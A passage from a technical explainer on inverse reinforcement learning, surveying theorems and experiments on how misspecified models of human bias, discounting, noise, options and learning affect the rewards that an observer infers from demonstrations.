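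The same thing happens if the observer is wrong about the dynamics, or how likely each action is to lead to each result. Suppose it believes the left-hand cupboard contains clean mugs on half of all mornings. It can add 100 to the reward for finding mugs there and subtract 100 from the reward for finding none without changing the expected reward it calculates for looking. If the cupboard really has mugs on 60% of mornings, this adjustment raises the actual expected reward of looking there by 20.

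These examples need a reward function with several adjustable parts. Skalse and Abate note that if only one event carries any reward, such as a finished cup of tea, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, and getting it wrong may do no harm. A robot that has to learn a single goal is therefore at less risk than a system trying to learn everything the woman cares about.

Even when the behavioural model is exactly right, none of the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies in an environment with different dynamics. This weakens IRL's main advantage over behavioural cloning. The optimal policies are certain to remain right only if nothing but the starting state changes.

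### How large the errors can be

The 2023 theorems required exact equivalence. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct behaviour, but left the question for later. They answered it in their 2024 paper, with a less reassuring result than they had expected.

Skalse and Abate measure error with a distance called STARC. The calculation first removes any part of each reward function that does not affect how it ranks policies, such as the 90 and 100 in the kitchen example when the discount factor is 0.9. It then scales what remains to a standard size and takes half the distance between the two results. A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. A small distance guarantees that someone who optimises the wrong reward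 loses at most a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

With this measure, they prove that an error below 0.5 can't be guaranteed if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the real one. The worst case is therefore about as bad as picking a reward function at random. The same is true if the assumed dynamics are wrong, even for a single action in a single state. The theorems cover optimal, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy demonstrators, and probably most other models that discount the future exponentially. It is an open question whether a similar result holds for people who discount in other ways. A wrong β is still harmless because it doesn't change the ranking.

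Another theorem concerns any small difference between the assumed and real policies. It applies to every continuous model, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, where a small change in reward produces a small change in behaviour. Under any such model, two reward functions that rank policies in almost opposite orders can produce arbitrarily similar policies.

The simplest case is someone who barely has a preference. With β = 1, a woman chooses tea over coffee 50.25% of the time if tea is worth 0.01 more to her, and 49.75% of the time if coffee is worth 0.01 more. These preferences are opposites, with a STARC distance of 1, but an error of half a percentage point in the model or the data is enough to mistake one for the other. Excluding small reward functions doesn't remove the problem, because a reward function can be large only in the parts that never affect a choice.

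STARC ignores how much a person cares, because it scales every reward function to the same size. Someone who is almost indifferent loses little if a machine gets her preference backwards, but this case still matters because the observer usually can't tell that the stakes are low. A woman with strong preferences who chooses carelessly, with a β close to 0, would also pick tea about half the time.

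### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied the same problem and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In their set-up, the reward function has unknown parameters θ, and the observer picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model. They measure error as the squared distance between the inferred and true θ.

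They measure how wrong the model is by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's real policy π* and the assumed policy π̃. In one state, this is

KL = Σ π*(a) log(π*(a) / π̃(a)), summed over the actions a.

It is 0 if the two policies agree. If she opens the mug cupboard 73% of the time and the plate cupboard otherwise, it is about 0.001 when the model predicts 75% for the mug cupboard, and 0.26 when the model predicts 95%.

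Their first theorem is as negative a result as any in Skalse and Abate. It covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a dial. For any recorded data and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model's in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its maximum possible value.

In one example, a demonstrator chooses a single number between 0 and 1. Low numbers earn the highest reward when the parameter θ is near 0, and high numbers do when θ is near 1. The demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model except when θ is below 0.001. In that case, a tiny range of numbers around the recorded choice becomes a billion times more likely than the model predicts. If the range is narrow enough, this hardly changes the overall policy. But if the recorded choice is 1, the observer infers that θ is near 1 when it is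 really near 0.

Hong and colleagues argue that nobody is likely to behave like this. The demonstrator's bias has to fall exactly on the actions that happen to be in the recording, and numbers just outside the range have to remain unlikely. Their second theorem excludes such cases with a condition on the policies, and bounds the error that remains:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence.

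The expectation is over the data the demonstrator might have produced, and the average is over the states she actually visits.

The constant c comes from the condition of strong log-concavity. Under both the real and the assumed policy, the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. So once an action starts to become less likely as θ rises, raising θ further cannot make it more likely again. In Hong and colleagues' example, if someone already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will not make her switch to vanilla.

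The bound is less useful when c is smaller. Suppose the mug cupboard's Q-value exceeds the plate cupboard's by θ, where θ is between 0 and 3, and β is 1. The curve bends at a rate of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of opening the mug cupboard. This rate falls from 0.25 when θ is 0 to 0.045 when θ is 3, so c is at most 0.045 and the multiplier 2/c is at least 44. The next table compares the bound for a multiplier of 44 with the observer's actual error.

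| Model expects mugs | She chooses mugs | KL divergence | Bound on the error in θ | Real error in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 73% | 0.001 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 73% | 0.26 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

The bound is informative for a good model, but for a poor one it exceeds the whole range of θ and rules nothing out. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving the maximum error it allows requires a model with a quarter of the KL divergence.

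The condition can fail even for sensible behaviour. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so its probability falls and then rises as θ increases. Something similar can happen whenever one action serves two purposes. For example, walking into the kitchen is a good move for someone who badly wants tea, and also for someone who doesn't want tea but has left her phone there.

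They also derive upper bounds on the KL divergence for a demonstrator with the wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the dynamics. Both bounds grow in proportion to the size of the mistake, but they are loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is about 9, roughly 35 times the divergence in the second row of the table. The case for optimism therefore depends mostly on their experiments.

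### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

The first tests used three grids of 8 by 4 squares. A goal square was worth 3, and the observer had to infer this number. A waypoint worth 1 was closer to the start, and the demonstrator could stop and stay there. Lava squares trapped anyone who entered. On 30% of moves, the demonstrator went in a different direction from the one intended.

Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk and headed past the lava toward the goal when the waypoint was the sensible choice. Others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint. The observer assumed neither bias. In all three grids, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence, and small divergences led to small errors.

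The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down on a pad. The unknown θ was the pad's horizontal position. The pattern was the same for simulated pilots who misjudged the power of their sideways thrusters and for pilots who had not finished training. (Separate theorems cover demonstrators who improve over time.)

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off to one side. The researchers cloned a single policy from all ten players' recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They started with an observer that assumed near-optimal play and gradually mixed the human policy into its model. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the human policy's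 share rose.

This supports the idea that better models of people lead to better inferences, but the test was easy. Every intermediate model was a mixture of near-optimal play and the correct model, so all the errors shrank together. In practice, a researcher who improves a model of human behaviour might fix one bias and leave another that it had been cancelling out. The observer also had only one number to find in both the grids and the game. The pad's position is the goal of a task, and it is much easier to infer than what the ten players valued.

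### Why the two pairs of theorems disagree

The pessimistic and optimistic results are mathematically compatible, and they differ partly in what counts as success. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, a model fails if there is one bad pair of reward functions, even if it works for nearly all the others. Hong and colleagues' bound is an average over the data a particular demonstrator would produce. Skalse and Abate acknowledge the difference and suggest narrowing it by proving robustness only for a set of likely reward functions, such as simple ones. The guarantee would then hold with the probability that the true reward is in that set.

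They also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the squared error in θ. If the true θ is 0.1 and the inferred θ is −0.1, this error is only 0.04, but the observer may have the person's preference backwards. If the true θ is 1 and the inferred θ is 100, the error is 9,801, but the ranking of policies may be exactly right. Skalse and Abate object to the measure for these reasons. STARC avoids both problems but treats a reversed preference as equally serious whether the person cares a lot or hardly at all.

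A more specific cause of the disagreement over discounting is that strong log-concavity excludes the kind of reward functions behind Skalse and Abate's result. Suppose θ sets the size of the adjustments in the phone example, so that θ = 1 means subtracting 90 and adding 100, and θ = 2 means twice as much. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 predicts the same behaviour for every value of θ. The log-probability curve is then flat, so c is 0 and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues assume that a single θ fits the data best, which rules out these reward functions too. They regard ambiguity as a separate problem from misspecification, but in Skalse and Abate's proofs a tiny misspecification is so damaging because of the ambiguity.

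The optimistic theorem therefore suits tasks in which engineers have already reduced the reward to a few numbers, each with a visible effect on behaviour. When an observer is learning what a person values, there is seldom reason to think the possible rewards are so restricted, so the pessimistic theorems better describe what the observer can guarantee. They are a poor guide to how often the observer will be wrong, because neither side has measured how often people's real preferences fall among the bad cases.

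### Watching the same person in different surroundings

Changing the environment can remove some of the ambiguity, as the ten-second kettle would. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the observer choose the environment for each demonstration. The observer first cycles through the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

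In one test, a simulated expert moved through 100 mazes with the same three goals but different walls. An observer that chose which mazes to watch from the start learned as much from 20 demonstrations as an observer that cycled through the mazes learned from 100. The first observer often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In those mazes the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the squares it could reach were worth the same. The observer could infer this because it knew exactly how the expert behaved when it had nothing to gain.

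The main theorems assume this knowledge, but an extension covers experts who don't quite fit the model. It requires that some reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. This allows for someone who is slightly mistaken about the aim of a task, or who acts more or less randomly than the observer assumes. The inferred reward then has an extra error, proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best possible performance, and no number of demonstrations removes it. If the only mistake is in the assumed randomness, the limit on the expert's shortfall grows with the square of that mistake. (A wrong β costs something here, unlike in Skalse and Abate's results, because Villin and colleagues count a bonus for varied behaviour as part of the score.)

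A habit is unlikely to meet this requirement. In her own kitchen, the woman goes to the cupboard where the mugs used to be. She has no such habit in a friend's kitchen, so a reward function that explains her mistake at home would predict the wrong behaviour there. The experiments didn't test such cases, because every simulated expert followed the assumed model exactly.

### Reward functions that no demonstrator rules out

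The most recent alternative, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), assumes neither an optimal demonstrator nor a formula for how people make mistakes. It requires only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and it keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. These reward functions make up the feasible reward set.

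Let d_k list the discounted share of time that demonstrator k spends on each action in each state, and let ε_k be the limit on that demonstrator's shortfall. A reward function r stays in the set if, for every k,

(the best total that any policy could earn under r) − r · d_k ≤ ε_k.

Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, so that ε has a fixed meaning. Let p be the reward for looking at the phone and 1 − p the reward for watching the kettle. If the woman always looks at her phone and ε is 0.2, every p of at least 0.4 is possible. She probably prefers the phone, but she might slightly prefer the kettle. If a man with the same limit always watches the kettle, his behaviour rules out every p above 0.6, which leaves only values from 0.4 to 0.6.

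Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of candidate reward functions. Kim and colleagues prove two results about when this set comes close to the set of reward functions that make the truly best behaviour optimal. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators spends its time nearly as an optimal demonstrator would. The second applies when, for every seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator's limit excludes it, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. A group of people who are each good at a different part of a task may meet this second condition.

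The experiments tested both cases in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Each demonstrator took the ordinary route past any shortcut it didn't know. The scores measure how far the truly best behaviour falls short under the inferred reward, so 0 is ideal.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more shortcut than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
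| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different shortcut | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, maximum-entropy IRL learned almost nothing more from 20 demonstrators than from one. It fits a single reward to all the data and tends to reward common behaviour, but 19 of the 20 demonstrators passed each shortcut without using it. The feasible-set method applies each demonstrator's limit separately, so the one demonstrator that used a shortcut still affected the inferred reward. A test with a language model gave a similar result. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and the model learned with the feasible-set method preferred a perfect answer to a slightly faulty one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

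The method assumes that every declared limit is valid, rather than that the demonstrator is optimal. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward function, while one that is too high excludes very little. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking the results. The theory also assumes that all the demonstrators share one true reward, so the range from 0.4 to 0.6 describes neither person if the woman really likes her phone and the man really likes watching kettles.

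Even with perfect limits, the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found remains, because a reward function that gives everything the same value always stays in the set. Kim and colleagues therefore select a reward function that separates the demonstrators as clearly as possible from a policy known to be worse. Knowing that this policy is worse helps the method avoid concluding that the woman wants nothing.

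The limit rules out the explanation that she always does the opposite of what she wants, because her shortfall would then be as large as possible. But a shortfall is measured against the true reward, so whoever sets the limit must already know roughly how well she does by her own standards. A driving instructor can often judge this for a learner trying to park, but it is much harder to judge how far someone's phone use falls short of what she would want.

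## Experiments with simulated demonstrators whose biases are known

To measure how wrong an inferred reward is, a researcher needs to know the true one, but can't look up what a real person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that people's own answers about what they want may be biased too, and that experimenters who misjudged those biases would never find out. Experimenters also can't isolate a single bias in a real person, because people have several at once.

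In a simulation, the researcher writes a reward function and a planning program with a chosen flaw, then gives an inference algorithm only the resulting behaviour. The algorithm's error is the difference between the reward it infers and the one the researcher wrote. Most of these experiments, including Hong and colleagues' with gridworlds and lunar lander, date from 2016 to 2022.

### A walk past the doughnut shop

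Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, simulated people walking through a small town to find a meal. Some have false beliefs about which places are open. Others discount the future hyperbolically, multiplying the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. Their preferences can reverse as the rewards get closer. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

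Suppose k is 1 and Alice assigns a value of 10 to a meal at the vegetarian cafe and 6 to doughnuts. The nearest doughnut shop is 7 steps away. The cafe is 11 steps away in another direction, and the shortest route to it passes a second branch of the doughnut shop after 8 steps.

| Where Alice is | Discounted value of doughnuts | Discounted value of the cafe |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/8 = 0.75 (nearest branch) | 10/12 = 0.83 |
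| One step from the second branch | 6/2 = 3 | 10/5 = 2 |

Evans and colleagues call a walker naive if she plans as if her later self will share her present preferences. Alice, a naive walker, sets out for the cafe but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. A sophisticated walker with the same tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

A model with ordinary exponential discounting can't explain Alice's walk. The value of the cafe relative to the second branch stays the same along the street, so nothing she passes could change her mind. She would have either gone to the nearest branch for doughnuts or kept walking to the cafe. Under this model, part of the trip has to be a random error, and the meal she ate becomes evidence that she likes doughnuts.

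Evans and colleagues built an algorithm that considers combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise, and calculates how well each combination explains the observed behaviour. They gave it three trips by one walker, two ending at the doughnut shop and one taking a longer route to the cafe. It estimated a 0.59 probability that the walker preferred the cafe. A version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the cafe trip to noise.

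They judged these answers against human opinion rather than a known reward. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% chose the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the group was almost evenly split. This suggests only that people don't simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one. In another experiment, 120 people saw two trips suggesting that the walker liked the cafe, then rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for a walk like Alice's. Without those two trips, both people and the algorithm favoured other explanations, such as that the walker didn't know the nearer branch was open.

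### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Evans and colleagues had to list the possible biases in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn whatever bias a demonstrator had. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer that assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether she underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

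They modelled the demonstrator's planning with a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning algorithm. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. If the rewards are known, training adjusts the network until its policies match the demonstrator's. Once the network is trained, the same procedure can hold it fixed and adjust the reward until the policies match.

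Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that this can't work without further assumptions. The first assumption is that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, so that one network can serve for thousands of maps. This still leaves open the possibility that the demonstrator always does the opposite of what it wants. Shah and colleagues therefore added one of two others:

- The observer knows the true reward in some tasks, in this case 7,000 of 8,000.
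- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and training then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

Each task was a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The six demonstrators were an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two planners that were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would go as intended. Each also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann rule. The score was the reward a robot earned by planning perfectly with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

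| Method | Six noise-free demonstrators | Six noisy demonstrators | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, demonstrator assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, demonstrator assumed Boltzmann-rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, bias learned with some known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, bias learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, bias learned with neither aid | 3% | 3% | 3% |
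| Exact planner, demonstrator assumed optimal | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Learning the bias gave the best overall averages. For noise-free demonstrators, however, it did no better than assuming optimality, and an exact planner that assumed optimality did better still. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator usually reaches the best square eventually, which shows the observer where that square is. A robot that goes there and stays earns nearly the full score. The score is therefore a good test of finding a task's goal but a weak one of learning how much the demonstrator cares about the other six squares.

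The exact planner scored only 9% with a demonstrator whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise, because random steps could only be interpreted as preferences. Learning helped most with the two demonstrators that were both noisy and subject to temptation. When rewards were known for some tasks, it scored about 99% with both, compared with 77% and 75% for the Boltzmann assumption.

The version that learned with neither aid is a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because it predicted behaviour best but its inferred rewards were almost useless. After the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, while no other version predicted more than 64%.

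Shah and colleagues concluded that learning a bias improved results less than planning with an approximate network worsened them. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact and correct model earned 98% of the possible reward, compared with 87% for the network trained with known rewards.

Later work has partly reversed this conclusion. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reran the benchmark 30 times with a network that maps a policy directly to a reward function without modeling the planning. It scored close to the maximum for every demonstrator and always matched or beat the earlier method with known rewards. The main obstacle seems to have been the planning network rather than learning from data.

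The method also works when the demonstrator's behaviour is systematically wrong. In one test, a simulated robot arm circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from its goal. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.93 for closeness to the goal, where 1 is the goal and 0 is the starting distance. Training on the true reward gave 0.96, while three standard imitation methods moved the arm further from the goal than it had started.

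This required 1,280 training tasks with known rewards and 10,000 labelled states for each. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the score fell to 0.50. The demonstrators must also behave the same way after training as during it. Because the labels supply information that behaviour lacks, a demonstrator who reliably does the wrong thing becomes as easy to interpret as one who does the right thing. An engineer can provide such labels for a robot arm, but to use the method on the woman in the kitchen, someone would already have to know what many people like her wanted when they looked at their phones.

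### When a mistake reveals more than a good decision

Chan and colleagues began by giving the observer a correct model of the demonstrator's bias, to see how much it could then learn. They took the formula that a standard planner uses to update the value of a state,

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γV(s′)), summed over the possible next states s′,

and changed one part at a time.

| Part of the formula | Biases |
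|---|---|
| Choosing the maximum | Boltzmann noise |
| The probabilities P | A mistaken sense of control over chance; optimism or pessimism |
| The reward r | Prospect bias, a distorted perception of gains and losses |
| Adding present and future reward | Caring mostly about the most intense moment |
| Discounting | Discounting too steeply; planning only a few steps ahead; hyperbolic discounting |

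They tested these eight biases in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. With 30 recorded steps, every bias except prospect bias could reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour did. An optimistic demonstrator gave the best result. However, the comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, and extreme strengths often made inference worse.

The simplest example is a choice between nothing and an option worth θ. A rational demonstrator takes the option every time, whether θ is 1 or 4, so the observer can't tell the two values apart. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 98% of the time if θ is 4. The observer can therefore infer θ from enough choices, provided it knows β.

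The same effect appeared in simulated driving, where a car had to merge between two slower cars. The observer had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. One who planned only three or five steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough.

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained about the weight (maximum 1.39) | Similarity of inferred and true rewards (1 = same direction) | Share of the possible reward earned |
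|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.86 |

A gain of 0.696 is roughly equivalent to raising the probability of the true weight from 25% to 50%. The last two columns come from a second inference method, whose search was easier because it started from the true reward. Even so, for the far-sighted driver it inferred a very different reward function, which still earned 86% of the possible reward. Such an error is acceptable in a robot that only has to merge, but not in a system meant to learn what the driver cares about.

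Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume Boltzmann rationality whatever the demonstrator's real bias was. This harmed the observer's learning far more than any difference between the biases did, and the observer could end up worse off than if it had ignored the demonstrations. For example, a short-sighted demonstrator takes a small nearby reward because it can't see a larger one further away. An observer that assumes the demonstrator saw both concludes that the small reward must be nearly as good as the larger one.

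This result is compatible with Shah and colleagues' finding that assuming optimality often does little harm, because the two groups scored inference differently. Chan and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to the true reward function, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. An observer that ignores the demonstrations gives each of the 64 possible reward functions a probability of 1.6%, while one that is confidently wrong may give the true one 0.1% and so score worse. The second observer could still score highly on Shah and colleagues' grids if it had found the best square.

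The observer's model of the demonstrator's bias doesn't need to be perfect. In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning too few steps ahead and discounting too steeply. Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments directly.

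### Routines and unnoticed options

All these demonstrators choose one action at a time from every action available to them. People often choose among familiar routines instead. In *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cundy and Filan (2018) describe someone crossing a city who considers walking or taking a taxi, but never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. An observer that assumes she weighed every option may conclude that she likes being in taxis.

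Cundy and Filan experimented with a simulated taxi driver on a five-by-five grid. Each move carried a penalty of 1, except moves into a few penalty-free squares, which the observer had to identify. The driver had routines for reaching certain places, such as a workplace next to one of the pick-up points, and sometimes went to one of these places first and then doubled back. Their algorithm adds up the probabilities of every combination of routines and single moves that could have produced the recorded route.

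After five trips, this algorithm assigned the true reward function a probability of 0.55, without being given the routines the driver knew. Standard IRL assigned it less than 0.03. In a simpler test, where the algorithm was given the routines, each additional trip lowered the probability that standard IRL assigned to the true reward. The better model requires more computation, because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of places a routine can lead to.

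A related error is misjudging which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she hasn't noticed the cheaper ones. She would buy the only packet she saw whatever her tastes, so the purchase reveals nothing about them. Suppose an observer believes she compared the two packets, but is unsure whether the flashy one is worth 1 more to her than the plain one or 1 less. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives the purchase a probability of 73% in the first case and 27% in the second. One purchase moves the observer's odds that she prefers the flashy packet to 2.7 to 1, and three move them to 20 to 1.

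To see which mistakes of this kind matter, Freedman and colleagues generated random sets of options on grids with lava. The median loss of reward was 0 for every type of mistake they tested, but the worst type averaged a loss of 2.06, with one case near 25. In the worst type, the robot's model of the person left out some of her real options and included others she didn't have, among them the best option overall. Her choice could then be the worst option in the model, which led the robot to infer the opposite of what she wanted. When the model contained all her real options as well as the better one, the average loss was 0.23. They suggest assuming too many options rather than too few.

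In one test, a simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, so she takes a long route that crosses some lava. The robot wrongly assumes that she also considered a route that avoids the lava but stops elsewhere, and it treats her as having rejected that route. The resulting errors in its inferences reduce reward by 0.67. This is the reverse of wrongly taking the last frame as the goal, because here the demonstration did have to end at the goal and the robot failed to account for that.

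People can also overlook a hazard. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated drivers who tend not to notice ice, on which the car slides sideways 40% of the time. They gave a standard IRL method the true reward and let it add bonuses for driving on ice. The resulting driver was more erratic than the original, sometimes missed the destination, and mostly avoided one of two icy patches, although the original had crossed both about equally often. None of the few kinds of bonus they tried reproduced the effect of not noticing the ice.

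One method takes the true reward as given and infers what a driver tends to overlook. It recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten scenes taken from real traffic, with 12 minutes of driving from each. In simpler grids, a tendency to ignore traffic cones was easier to detect than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that the simulated drivers usually paid attention to parked cars despite the bias, so the bias had little effect on their behaviour.

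### Whether real people have these biases

Simulation can show what an algorithm would infer if people had a particular bias, but not whether they have it. The demonstrators in these experiments mostly had one bias, sometimes with noise added, and kept it unchanged in every task, although simulated learners are an exception. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that a bias stays the same across tasks, because people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

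Cundy and Filan also tested their model on real people, using thousands of games of Wikispeedia, in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The game assigns the target article, so the researchers knew each player's goal. The algorithm had to tell the target from another article that was equally far away, so guessing at random would be right half the time. Standard IRL averaged 62% accuracy, and adding routines, such as heading for the article on the United States, raised this to 66%. This gain is small compared with the one for the simulated taxi driver, who planned with the kind of routines the algorithm assumed. The researchers left out every game in which a player used the back button, which removed many of the clearest mistakes.

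Simulated people can also be too consistent. In a study with eight participants, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that real people often gave different ratings to robot behaviours that earned similar rewards, whereas simulated raters did not.

Recordings of real people might not show which bias they have. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that an observer who sees only choices, not their outcomes, can't distinguish a person who consistently misperceives outcomes from an unbiased person in different surroundings. For example, a woman who mistakes a fixed share of dull messages for interesting ones would check her phone as often as an unbiased woman who receives more interesting messages.

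## Demonstrators who are still learning

Nearly all the simulated demonstrators in those experiments had the same flaw on their last trial as on their first, but people change more than that. When the woman first makes tea in a friend's kitchen, she opens four cupboards before she finds the mugs, and on her next visit she goes straight to them. Standard IRL fits one reward function and one fixed policy to both visits, so it has to treat the three extra cupboards as preferences or noise, even though she opened them to find out what was inside.

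### Why exploration is not noise

Suppose her usual tea is worth 5 to her each morning, and a friend gives her a tin of another kind. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the new tea is worth 8 and an 80% chance that it is worth 2, which averages 3.2. She therefore expects to lose 1.8 on the morning she tries it. If it turns out to be better, though, she gains 3 on every later morning. Over 30 mornings, 29 of them after the trial, the expected gain from switching is 0.2 × 3 × 29 = 17.4. This is more than the 1.8 she expects to lose, so she should try the new tea even though she expects to like it less.

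Suppose the new tea turns out to be worth 2, and she never drinks it again. An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 compares how often she chose each tea. After ten mornings the count is nine to one, and the observer infers that the usual tea is better by ln 9, or 2.2. After a hundred mornings it infers ln 99, or 4.6, although the true difference is still 3. The formula does not account for the order of her choices. Random choices of the new tea would be spread across the hundred mornings, but she drank it once, at the start, and stopped when she knew what it was like.

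In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) give the example of someone trying out ways to organise a desk. A robot that assumes she already knows what she likes will infer the wrong preferences from these trials. They add that a learner's mistakes depend on what she has seen so far and can reinforce themselves. If her first cup of a new tea is stale, she may avoid that tea for years, even though she would have enjoyed it. Observers face the same difficulty with operators who explore a new grip while recording robot demonstrations, and with children at play.

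### Apples and bananas

A demonstrator who is still learning can also reveal things that one who has finished learning cannot. In the simplest example in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020), a demonstrator chooses twice between actions A and B. Normally A produces an apple and B a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. The observer sees each action and the fruit that follows, and must infer which fruit the demonstrator prefers.

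Suppose the fruit she likes is worth 1 and the other −1, and she chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. A settled demonstrator already knows the probability ε of a swap. If she likes apples and swaps never happen, she picks A 88% of the time. As swaps become more common, her choice matters less to her. When ε is 0.5, each action produces an apple half the time, so she has no reason to favour either, and an observer can't infer her taste from her choices.

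A learner starts with an estimate of 0 for both actions, so her first choice is random and uninformative. Suppose she picks A and gets an apple. If she likes apples, her estimate for A rises to 1 and she picks A again 73% of the time. If she likes bananas, the estimate falls to −1 and she picks A again 27% of the time. Seeing her pick A again therefore moves the observer's odds to 2.7 to 1 in favour of apples.

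| Probability of a swap | A settled apple-lover picks A | A learner who likes apples repeats A after an apple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 73% |

The last column never changes because the learner reacts only to the fruit she received and doesn't know the true odds. In the bottom row, her reaction doesn't help her, since the next fruit is equally likely to be either kind whatever she does, but it still shows which she likes. When swaps are rare, the settled demonstrator is better to watch, partly because both of her choices are informative.

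Giles and Chan also tested the ambiguity from the earlier phone example, where subtracting 90 from one reward and adding 100 to the next left behaviour unchanged. They built four reward functions that differ only by such adjustments. A settled demonstrator behaves identically under all four, so the observer couldn't tell from 500 recorded attempts which function was the true one. After 500 attempts by a learner with β = 5, the observer was practically certain, because adjustments that cancel out in the long run still affect what a beginner does while learning.

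### A grid with 25 possible rewards

Giles and Chan then used a five-by-five grid with one hole and two goal squares. Each goal square was worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes 25 possible reward functions, so the observer initially gave each function a probability of 4%. The demonstrator learned the grid by Q-learning while the observer watched 181 attempts.

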